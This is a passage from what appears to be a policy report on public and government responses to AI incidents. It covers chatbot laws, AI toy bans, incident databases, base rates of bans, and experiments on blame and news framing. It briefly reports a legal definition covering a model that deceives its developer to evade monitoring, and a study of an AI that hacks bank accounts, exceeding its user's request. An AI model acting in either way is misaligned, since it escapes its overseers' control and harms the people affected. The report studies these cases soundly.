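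Two weeks earlier, California had passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, which can keep up a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine and have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. For minors, they must also block sexual content and suggest regular breaks, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). These duties are at steps 1 and 2.

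Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the same day. AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering companion chatbots to minors unless they could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom objected that this might amount to a total ban on minors using them. Setzer's and Raine's deaths were both well known by then, so sympathy for the victims was enough to get safety rules enacted but not a ban.

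Other states mostly chose gradual rules too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states in early 2026. About a dozen states had enacted companion-chatbot laws by mid-2026, all requiring disclosure and a crisis procedure, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Arizona's governor also vetoed a chatbot bill.

The laws became stricter in the autumn. On 10 September, Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The company would have had more reason to resist a law that barred minors from its chatbots altogether. McQue found that technology companies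 were also trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their main products.

New York went further on 28 October with a law that, from 1 January 2027, bans companion chatbots from using any of a dozen "unsafe" features with children, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). They may not flatter a child, encourage secrecy or suggest that they have emotions or a real relationship with the child. A court could order a company that breaks the law to shut its chatbot down. Formally this is step 2, because companies can still offer chatbots that follow the rules. But claiming feelings or a relationship is much of what makes a chatbot a companion, so in practice the law may come close to step 3 for minors.

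The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would ban AI companions for minors outright. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 22 votes to 0 in late April 2026. Bereaved parents were in the room, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office. Garcia and the parents of a 16-year-old had testified the year before, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*. The bill was still waiting for a full Senate vote at the end of June, and in late October ABC News described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

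Opponents of the GUARD Act argue that its harm to young people would outweigh its benefits. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, contends that AI companions can serve minors as tutors, coaches or therapists. It also objects that age checks restrict free speech and that a ban leaves parents no say. The House has preferred a much weaker measure. It passed its KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 in June, and the act's main requirement for chatbots would be to disclose that they are AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced rival bills that were likely to clash with the House's, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

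### A ban on toys that had hurt nobody

California did adopt one outright ban on companion chatbots, which applies to toys. Until 1 January 2031, SB 867 prohibits making or selling any toy for children under 16 that contains a companion chatbot, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 1, and the Senate passed it unanimously. Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, said that it "hits the pause button", according to his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*. The law is a moratorium on one use, which is step 3.

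Sewell Setzer, the main victim cited in support of California's bill on chatbot toys, had used Character.AI but never such a toy. Children Now's *SB 867* (2026), a fact sheet from the charity that sponsored the bill, describes his case. A California State Assembly document also does, adding that "this same technology is being put into toys". The evidence about toys themselves came from researchers, who had got the toys to discuss sex and say where to find knives and matches.

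Newsom signed the toy ban on the same day as SB 1119. The governor, the legislature and the political climate were the same for both laws, and supporters of both could point to a teenager's death. Yet California banned chatbots in toys and set time limits for those on phones and computers. The most likely reason is that banning general chatbots would have been more disruptive. Millions of teenagers already use them for homework and much else, and some of the world's largest companies supply them. AI toys were new, few families would miss them, and ordinary toys could replace them. The children's ages may also have mattered, since people tend to accept tighter restrictions on products for small children.

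### How much does an identifiable victim explain?

Psychologists have found that people sometimes give more help to one identified person than to a larger number of anonymous ones, a pattern called the identifiable-victim effect. In the best-known experiment, published by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic in 2007, people who had just earned five dollars could donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. They gave an average of $2.38 after reading about a seven-year-old girl named Rokia and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of people. But a 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found only a very small average effect across studies, and a large replication of the Rokia experiment in 2023 found no effect. The studies also measured help for victims, mostly donations, and willingness to help doesn't necessarily mean support for a ban.

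Named victims seem to matter most in getting legislators to act at all. Parents can testify, and legislators find it awkward to vote against a bill in front of them. The 22–0 vote on the GUARD Act and the 409–2 vote on the Take It Down Act are consistent with this. But the victims may not have determined how strict the measures were, since the same deaths led to disclosure rules in some states, design rules in New York and a veto in Arizona.

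| Scandal and place | Victims in the public argument | Main measure | Step | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, United States | Taylor Swift, teenage girls | Crime to publish images (3), removal within 48 hours (2) | 2–3 | In force |
| Grok, Southeast Asia | Women and children in altered photographs | Three countries block the service | 3 | All lifted within about three weeks |
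| Grok, European Union | The same | Ban on nudification apps (3), safeguards for other systems (2) | 2–3 | In force since 2 December |
| Face recognition, San Francisco | Imagined | Ban on use by city departments | 3 | In force |
| Face recognition, New Orleans | George Floyd, indirectly | Ban on police use | 3 | Loosened in 2022 |
| Face recognition, Detroit | Robert Williams, Porcha Woodruff | Limits on arrests | 2 | In force |
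| Chatbots, California | Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine | Disclosure, crisis procedures, time limits | 1–2 | SB 243 in force, SB 1119 signed |
| Chatbots in toys, California | Sewell Setzer, by analogy | Moratorium until 2031 | 3 | Signed |
| Companion chatbots, New York | Children in general | Ban on a dozen features for minors | 2, close to 3 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Companion chatbots, Congress | Setzer, Raine and others | Ban for minors | 3 | Not law |

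In most of the step 3 cases, legislators could easily separate the offending use from the rest of AI. Nobody publicly defends making fake nude pictures of schoolgirls. Police did defend face recognition, and the ban on it is the one that several places have relaxed. How easily a use can be separated also helps explain why legislators have tried to keep only minors away from companion chatbots. In November 2025, OpenAI was sued by the families of several adults who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. These adults were just as identifiable as Setzer and Raine, but no one has seriously tried to bar adults from chatbots. An age limit is familiar because governments already stop children from gambling and buying alcohol, while a ban for adults would take a popular product from people whom the law expects to decide for themselves.

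A sympathetic victim and a use of AI that can be stopped on its own do not always lead to drastic regulation. Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises, could be switched off without taking any car off the road. In 2024 the American road safety regulator counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a role. News reports around the world named several of the dead. The main federal remedy was a recall of about two million cars for a software update that gave drivers more warnings. Autopilot had many satisfied users, and it was easy to blame the driver. Experiments can isolate how the driver's role affects such judgements better than case histories can.

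The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had far more victims. Tax officials wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud, partly with the help of software that scored applications for risk. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The tax authority dropped the software, but the Netherlands kept using algorithms in public administration, with a public register and a new supervisor. So many government offices use risk scoring that no single ban could have removed it easily, and people were mostly angry at the officials and ministers who had ignored the parents' complaints.

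Scandals that led to a ban are easier to find than those that faded, so these cases are not a random sample. The drawbacks of a ban are also easier to judge once someone has passed or vetoed it. With those reservations, whether a scandal had victims seems to explain why it reached the legislature better than what the legislature did. A narrow ban with few drawbacks can also reduce the pressure for a broader one, since politicians who have outlawed nudification apps can say they have dealt with the problem.

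## What do AI incident databases show about the responses to incidents?

Incident databases are public catalogues, compiled mostly from news reports, that list incidents whether or not a ban followed. The four well-known ones count very different things, and none systematically tracks how governments respond.

### Four databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, lists alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors review it before publication. AIID had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, according to the website Globaia. The security site RockCyber gives totals of 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Both sites cite Stanford University's annual AI Index. The totals are not final because editors keep adding incidents to past years, according to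 Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) takes submissions in much the same way but has a wider scope. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) counted 905 entries in AIAAIC and 657 in AIID on 5 May 2024. The AIAAIC entries included Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images, and scientific journals publishing papers with AI-generated introductions. Many people would call these controversies but not incidents.

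The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an incident monitor that relies more on software than on submissions. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly cause harm) and unrelated news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives an average of about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, or 3,650 and 10,950 a year. The OECD puts the running total at about 17,629 in September 2026. One of that month's entries was a Chinese minister's warning about AI and national security.

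The fourth, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, classifies AIID's incidents by cause, type of risk and severity of harm, so its totals are not an independent check on AIID's.

### How the definition changes the count

In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, and its passenger got out. In May, a name-reading system at an Arizona college graduation reportedly skipped some graduates and announced others incorrectly. AIID lists both events. The OECD would probably call the Waymo case a hazard, since nobody was hurt. Neither event seems to be a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act, which limits the term to events involving death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights.

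California's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes events that the EU's leaves out. For example, a company must report if its model deceives the company to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm follows. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also describes how New York adopted California's definition in place of an earlier version that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Almost no incident in the databases would have met that earlier threshold.

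### What responses the news reports describe

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,705 entries: 1,200 from AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD. The study used one news article for each entry. From each article, a language model extracted every action that someone took after the incident, then gave that article's set of actions up to five labels.

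The researchers started from an MIT list of 23 kinds of safety measure in four categories: governance, technical security, operations and transparency. Many real responses did not fit the list, so the researchers added nine kinds, most of them in four new categories: restrictions on a system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial.

The model found no response in 2,803 articles, or 29%. The share was 5% for AIID and 35% for the OECD. The 29% includes articles that described no actual incident and web pages that no longer worked, so it is not the share of organisations that did nothing. The table covers 6,893 of the remaining entries, and each range gives the lowest and highest share among the three databases.

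| Reported response | Share of entries with a classified response |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or legislators | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction, suspension or withdrawal of a system, feature or use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, other financial remedies or market restrictions | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or a defensive reply | 3.3–4.4% |

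Restrictions therefore appeared in roughly 14–18% of all 9,705 entries. Entries had three or four labels on average and there was no label for apologies, so the study cannot show how often an organisation restricted a system instead of patching it or apologising. The closest label to patching is "incident response and recovery", which applied to 31% of the classified entries from AIID and 28% of those from AIAAIC.

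The study's "restriction" label also covers much more than step 3 of the response scale. It includes companies' own decisions and sometimes very mild measures. One entry received it after OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would remind users to take breaks and would stop answering personal questions directly. Another received it because its article mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated product. The entry about the news site CNET did not receive it, although CNET paused its AI-written articles.

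People found the label hard to apply too. When two annotators independently labelled the same 300 entries, one marked 39 as restricting a system or feature and the other marked 56. Overall, the model agreed with each annotator more closely than the annotators agreed with each other. Readers can reasonably trust the broad ranking in the table, but not a difference of a few points.

Government bans are even harder to find in these results, because the legal category combines them with lawsuits, fines, investigations and arrests. A single response can also be split between categories. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered limits on the use of Italians' data, which counted as regulation, while OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy, which counted as a restriction. On the response scale, these were a single stop at step 3, which ended that spring after OpenAI fixed several of the problems.

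Popchanovska and colleagues read only the first article linked to each incident, which is the study's biggest limitation for this report. An article from the day after the Cruise collision could not have mentioned the suspension three weeks later, or any later law. The researchers also counted promises as responses without checking whether anyone kept them. The study is best read as a description of early, publicly reported reactions.

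### What the news leaves out

Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the public databases depended on media coverage and voluntary submissions, but thought them valuable because regulators of earlier technologies had learned a lot from accidents. In the 1960s, for example, about 50,000 road deaths a year helped persuade Americans that carmakers should protect people during crashes, with seat belts and later airbags, as well as try to prevent crashes. This gradual regulation came from an accumulation of ordinary accidents, which a database can record well.

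Lupo also lists media coverage among the factors that determine whether an accident changes the rules. If that is right, a database built from news reports over-represents the incidents most likely to bring regulation, so bans would follow a larger share of recorded incidents than of all incidents.

A few people's choices also affect which incidents AIID records. Agarwal and Nene found that four named contributors had submitted about half of its incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that AIID added between May and July 2026, at least 15 of which concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched local news for earlier cases. These entries record incidents that foreign media had mostly ignored, but as Atherton warns, they don't measure how common such incidents are in Kosovo compared with elsewhere.

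Changes over time are also hard to interpret. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some grew, while coverage of others came and went or declined. Coverage of a theme can decline because journalists have turned to other topics. The OECD also says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so part of the rise in the totals may be due to journalists writing more about AI.

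AI incident databases mostly lack near misses that happen inside companies. Sidhu and colleagues point out that aviation and other mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. This gap is a serious problem for preventing accidents, but it matters less for explaining public opinion, since people cannot react to events they never hear about. Still, without these records, nobody can calculate how often a dangerous failure becomes public.

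The databases also lack fields for public opinion and later legislation. Agarwal and Nene found that AIID and AIAAIC shared only six fields: an identifier, title, description, date, developer and deployer. None of the other fields listed in their paper covers polls or laws.

### A base rate for drastic responses

Even so, the databases allow a rough estimate of how rarely an incident leads to a drastic response. AIID lists 362 incidents for 2025. No published study seems to have checked how many of them led a government to stop something, so the count has to come from known cases. Two of these, both at step 3, date from around December 2025. The Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspended Hellobike's robotaxi service after a car hit two pedestrians, and three countries blocked Grok over sexual deepfakes.

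2 ÷ 362 ≈ 0.55%

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07% to 2.0%. It allows for chance but not for cases missing from the count, and there are probably some. Cases are easy to miss. For example, AIID added the Zhuzhou case only in mid-2026, after the AI Index had published the total of 362. If a full search found ten cases in total, the rate would be 2.8%.

As a rough check, only one of the first 122 titles in Atherton's list (0.8%, interval 0.02% to 4.5%) mentions a government stop, and it is Zhuzhou again. This is also likely to be an underestimate, because titles usually describe the incident and not the response.

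For steps 4 and 5, the known count for 2025 is zero. This does not mean the chance is zero. Suppose each incident has the same probability *p* of leading to such a response. The chance that none of *n* incidents does so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a count of zero would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, the upper bound for 362 incidents is 0.83%, or about one in 120. A year without a suspension of a whole class of AI is therefore weak evidence against a risk such as one in 200 per incident, which would produce nearly two suspensions a year on average.

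The result depends heavily on what counts as one incident:

| What counts as one incident | Incidents in a year | Upper bound for steps 4–5 if there were none |
|---|---|---|
| An AIID entry | 362 | 0.83% |
| An OECD entry, at 10 a day | 3,650 | 0.08% |
| An OECD entry, at 30 a day | 10,950 | 0.03% |
| A group of three related AIID entries (hypothetical) | About 121 | 2.5% |

Governments behaved the same way in all four rows. The last row matters because the rule of three assumes that incidents are independent, and many are not. Fifteen faked videos from Kosovo's elections are weaker evidence of how governments respond than fifteen unrelated accidents would be. The Grok scandal could count as one incident, one per country or one per victim. Dating it to 2026 would halve the step 3 rate for 2025. According to Sidhu and colleagues, there is still no agreement on when an incident begins and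 ends, or whether a repeated failure counts again.

The OECD's software collects articles about an event for four days and is likely to record later articles as a separate event. A regulator's order three weeks after a crash could therefore appear as a new incident, and the crash would appear to have had no response.

An average over all incidents also combines very different events. Scams and political influence operations made up 52 of the 148 entries in Atherton's list. A government can prosecute a scammer, but it often has no single product or permit to suspend. The rate for robotaxi crashes is probably much higher than the average, so a forecast would need a base rate for similar incidents. Some responses to the incidents of 2025 may still be to come, since Europe adopted the Seveso Directive six years after the Seveso chemical accident.

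### What a better database would record

Existing proposals for better reporting concentrate on the harm and its technical causes. OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* is meant to help governments identify high-risk systems and understand new risks. To test what makes people and governments turn to drastic measures, a database would also need:

- the date when the public learned of the incident, separately from the date when it happened
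- every government response, with the institution, its step on the response scale, its dates and any reversal
- the company's own response, recorded separately
- whom officials, journalists and victims blamed, which may differ from the technical cause
- any bans or rules that someone had already proposed before the incident
- poll results from before and after, with the full wording and all the answer options
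- a code that links entries from the same episode, and a note of how editors found each one

Editors would have to return to each entry at fixed times, perhaps after a month, a year and three years, and note any case where they found no response. Otherwise, a blank field could mean either that there was no response or that nobody looked for one.

The polling field would stay empty for most entries, because pollsters rarely ask the right question just before an accident. Government responses would be much easier to collect, since laws and suspension orders are usually public. Checking AIID's 362 incidents for 2025 at half an hour each would take one person about five weeks, and would replace the count of two with one based on all 362 incidents.

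## Does it matter who is blamed?

Blame might explain why one incident leads to a fine and another to a ban, but incident databases don't systematically record whom people blamed. People may want a remedy aimed at whoever or whatever they hold responsible, though real cases fit this hypothesis only loosely.

| Who or what people blame | Remedy they should want | Step | A case that fits poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
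| The user | Criminal law | 3 if it outlaws a use of AI | Tesla's Autopilot: drivers were easy to blame, but Tesla had to update its cars |
| The company | Fines or a suspended licence | 2–3 | Three Mile Island: regulators paused licences for every company's new reactors |
| The regulator | Reform of the regulator or its rules | 1–2 | Fukushima: Japan wrote new rules but also kept its reactors idle |
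| The technology | A moratorium | 4 | Chernobyl: Soviet authorities modified the faulty design and kept using it |

In the nuclear cases, who was blamed seems more closely related to how long a halt lasted than to whether one happened. Americans after Three Mile Island and Japanese after Fukushima mostly blamed companies and regulators, and the suspensions at least partly ended. Italians after Chernobyl and Germans after Fukushima were readier to blame nuclear power itself, and their governments closed the reactors for good. But Italy and Germany already had strong anti-nuclear movements, which could have produced both the blame and the closures. Experiments test the effect of blame better because researchers can change who is at fault and keep the rest of the story the same.

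### Blaming the driver or the car

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described crashes in which a car driven jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. One was the main driver, and the other was supposed to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

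In the first study, 786 Americans gave a driver who made the only mistake a blame score between 81 and 87, whether the driver was human or machine. When both drivers failed to react, a human main driver scored 78 and the machine 53. With the roles reversed, the human scored 73 and the machine 57. When machines held both roles, each scored about 68, so machines received less blame when they shared the car with a person.

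The published version, Awad and Levine (2020), warns that the public may under-react to faults in automated cars and put too little pressure on regulators. The evidence for this weakened as the studies became more realistic. The gap in blame between human and machine was about 17 points in each of the first two studies and 11 points when participants read imitation newspaper articles. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, it was only 2.6 points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 4), and both drivers' blame scores were in the high 60s. People can evidently blame both heavily, and such a small gap seems unlikely to determine which remedy they want.

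Participants gave similar ratings whether they were asked about the car or the company that made it, which is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. If people don't distinguish between a machine and its maker, blaming "the AI" may not lead them to want a moratorium instead of a fine.

AI agents can act with much less human involvement than these cars. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people about an AI system that stole money by hacking bank accounts. When a user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and it chose to hack, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. They barely changed in a third version, where the AI sought power and chose its own goal. Only about 50 people read each version, so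 the study could have missed a modest difference.

In another experiment by Carro and Lagnado, mentioning the developer made people see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause. This suggests that when an agent goes beyond its instructions, people may blame the company as well as the AI. If the hypothesis is right, such an incident should produce more demand for a halt than a crime that someone commits using AI, but the researchers did not ask about policy.

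### Less outrage, but wider suspicion

People may also be less angry when a machine does something wrong than when a person does. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies, most of them about a technology firm that hired almost no women. In one study, 770 Americans read that either a personnel specialist or an algorithm had given women lower ratings. Average outrage was 73 out of 100 when the specialist was responsible and 61 when the algorithm was. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the difference. The effect was smaller in a broadly representative British sample, at 0.26 standard deviations instead of 0.42.

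Later work casts doubt on this explanation. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) summarises four studies of 1,252 people, who thought algorithms were more motivated by sexism than humans who did the same thing. It is only a conference abstract, but Bigman also worked on the earlier research, so the disagreement is not simply between rival groups. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people blamed an AI system's developer and user more when the explanation for its decision was discriminatory, but they did not blame the system itself more. People may therefore direct their anger about discrimination mainly at developers and users, whom a government can fine or prosecute without stopping the technology.

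But people can be less angry at an algorithm than at a person and still trust other algorithms less. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) used news stories about government errors. In one, Arkansas cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32, and the story attributed the decision to either an algorithm or a person. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely another state's algorithm, or another state's employee, was to make wrong calculations. The average was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the employee. The gap was again about half a point when different stories were used with a nationally representative sample and with people who had a background in technology.

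In a further study, Longoni and colleagues told all participants that 35–40% of unemployment benefit calculations were inaccurate, and the gap was still 0.67 points. This suggests that the gap is not just a result of people expecting computers to make more mistakes. Participants thought that algorithms resembled each other more than people do, which accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers stressed that both algorithms and people differ among themselves.

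These results are the best experimental reason to expect that some incidents will lead people to demand step 4 even if they aren't especially angry at anyone, as Slovic's idea of signal value predicts. But the effect is modest, and people who expect more errors might be satisfied with audits or human review. The results also suggest that companies could defend themselves after a competitor's accident by explaining how their own systems differ.

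### From blame to a remedy

Most of these experiments measured blame, outrage or expected errors, not what people wanted the government to do. Bigman and colleagues came closer by asking 225 men about legal liability, after telling them that rejected women were suing the firm. Agreement that the firm was liable averaged 67 out of 100 when a person had discriminated and 49 when an algorithm had. But the lawsuit alleged intentional discrimination, so participants who doubted that an algorithm could be prejudiced had a legal reason to side with the firm. They might still have wanted strict rules for hiring software.

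Changing how people explain a harm doesn't always change how they react to it. In another of Bigman's studies, people rated the algorithm as more prejudiced when it was described as human-like (60, up from 46), but their outrage stayed at 52.

Newer work studies remedies more directly. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI judged whether the victim, the user and the company deploying the AI had each caused the harm, intended it, had a duty to prevent it and been able to prevent it. The study also covers "liability cliffs", where a small change in someone's share of the fault greatly changes who pays. A verdict is closer to a remedy than a blame rating is, but a jury in such a case can only award damages, not suspend a technology. Coloumbe (2026), in *Public Opinion on Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, measures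 support for government AI and tolerance of its errors in an experiment with 8,000 Canadians. These measures are closer to policy preferences, but they don't cover blame.

The crash, hacking, hiring and mock-jury studies gave participants no regulator to blame, so they cannot test whether blaming one leads people to want reform. Regulators seldom cause a harm directly or intend it, so people would have to blame them for failing in a duty to prevent it. That may require knowing what powers the regulator had.

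### Who answers for real incidents

Outside the laboratory, it is often unclear who is responsible. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. For 48 of them, the database's editors had tagged news reports as responses, a tag meant for official statements from whoever had built or deployed the system. Only 5 of the 163 tagged reports met that definition. Many of the others described what victims, parents and legislators had done.

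Incidents with a known culprit were not more likely to have a response. One known organisation had both built and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Both the developer and the deployer were unknown in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with responses. This works out to a response in roughly 15% of incidents where both were unknown, compared with 4% where one known organisation had built and deployed the system. Each of these two rates is based on only about 15 incidents with responses. Editors also only began tagging responses in 2023, which may have favoured recent kinds of incident such as deepfakes.

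About 80% of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes. In 2023, fake nude images of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated among its students. Police never recovered the images. Parents organised meetings, a 14-year-old victim and her mother lobbied in Washington, and New Jersey promised a law against making and sharing such images. Richards and colleagues found that lawmakers responding to deepfake incidents focused almost entirely on the perpetrators and neglected the social media companies that helped them stay anonymous.

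This fits the prediction that blaming users leads to criminal law. But victims could not identify anyone to sue, and existing law offered them little. Richards and colleagues think this lack of recourse drove much of the response.

Companies often tried to shift the blame when they did respond. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-written articles under invented names, its publisher said a supplier had provided them. A hospital algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, and its developer pointed out that customers could have adjusted it. If the hypothesis is right, shifting blame could also change which remedy people want, because people who blame a customer have less reason to want the product withdrawn.

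Blaming users becomes harder when the same failure keeps happening. People usually blame the driver when a partly automated car crashes. But after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, the third such collision reported with an emergency vehicle, journalists asked why Tesla was allowed to offer an unfinished system. Even so, the main federal remedy stayed at step 2.

### What Americans fear and whom they distrust

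In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion. The poll had no question about who was to blame for any incident.

If the hypothesis is right, the 52% should favour controls on users, such as criminal penalties or limits on who may use the most powerful models, and the 33% should be more open to a halt. But fear of misuse can also be a reason for a halt. If a model could help anyone make a biological weapon, not building it might seem safer than policing millions of users. And someone who fears autonomous agents might be content with a rule that a person must approve the agents' most important actions. The 33% is close to the 30% who chose "stop" in the same poll, but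 based on the published totals, the overlap could be anything from nobody to all of the 30%.

Distrust of AI companies' leaders was much more common, at 74% of adults (45% had no trust in them at all and 29% had "not so much"). This makes it hard for companies to argue that the public should rely on their promises. Independent safety standards do not require the same trust, and 86% supported them even if they slowed development.

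Distrust often does not lead people to choose a halt. Only 30% chose "stop", so at least 44% of all adults distrusted the leaders but did not choose it (74 − 30). At least 60% both distrusted the leaders and supported independent standards (74 + 86 − 100). Outside supervision therefore seems acceptable to most people who distrust the companies. That could change if they came to believe, as Cruise's regulator did, that companies were hiding failures from inspectors.

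### Does blame come first?

A serious objection is that people may assign blame according to what they already think of AI. Someone who wants AI stopped has a reason to blame the technology for an accident, and someone who likes AI has a reason to blame a careless user. Views of Elon Musk similarly influenced reactions to Grok. A survey after an incident could therefore find that people who blamed the technology wanted a moratorium, even if blaming it had no effect on what they wanted.

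The most direct way to separate the two is to assign people different versions of a story at random. In one study, Bigman and colleagues varied who had programmed a discriminatory algorithm. Outrage averaged 5.8 on a seven-point scale when the programmers' company was known for treating women badly, and 5.0 when it was known for treating them equally. Because the versions were assigned at random, readers' earlier attitudes are unlikely to explain the difference.

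To test the whole hypothesis, researchers could have everyone read about the same accident but vary whether investigators in the story blame the user, the company, the regulator or a flaw shared by all such systems. Participants would then choose from remedies covering all five steps of the response scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for a halt from 30% to 35%, the study would need about 1,400 people for each version, or about 5,500 in total. A shared flaw would also make another accident seem more likely, and people might want a halt for that reason alone, so the researchers would have to vary the risk of another accident separately from the blame.

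It also helps to measure attitudes before people read the story. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 815 people in the United States before and after reading, including how they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility for harms. Bigman and colleagues found that people were initially more outraged at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a person, but their outrage rose less when they learned that the algorithm had discriminated. Measuring outrage only at the end would have confused dislike of automated hiring with the reaction to discrimination.

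Researchers can't randomly assign blame for a real incident, but they could interview the same people before and after one. This would show whether earlier attitudes predicted whom people blamed, and whether blame predicted changes in support for a halt among people who started with similar views. A better test would be possible if investigators unexpectedly cleared the operator and blamed the software during a survey. Researchers could then compare people interviewed just before the announcement with those interviewed just after.

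## Does media framing change what people ask for?

Most people learn about an AI incident, and whom to blame for it, from the news. Journalists can frame the same event as a machine out of control, a careless company or a crime, and each framing suggests a different remedy. In experiments, reading a single alarming article makes people noticeably more pessimistic about AI but changes their support for regulation much less. There is little evidence that it makes them prefer halting AI development over adopting safety rules.

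### How a framing experiment works

As in the experiments on blame, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, or none, and then ask everyone the same questions. The effect of an article is a difference between two averages:

effect = average answer of its readers − average answer of the control group

In a May 2024 experiment, researchers surveyed about 3,000 American adults. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI. Another read one of similar length on its risks, such as students no longer learning to write. A control group read only a short definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the risk article lowered expectations of how AI would affect jobs, health care and other parts of life by 0.80 points, and support for developing AI by 0.67. It raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The benefits article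 improved expectations by 0.40 points but did not significantly change views on regulation.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found a similar pattern among 2,142 Americans. Participants read about either the energy that AI can save or the electricity it consumes, and answered questions on scales from −100 to 100. Reading about electricity consumption lowered ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29.4 points and raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points. The second result is fragile because it passed the planned one-sided test (p = 0.027), but an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.054, just missing the usual 0.05 threshold.

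In both experiments, beliefs about AI's effects changed roughly four to five times as much as support for regulation. Beliefs fell by 13% of the scale in the first experiment and 15% in the second, while support for regulation rose by 3.5% and 2.7% of the scale.

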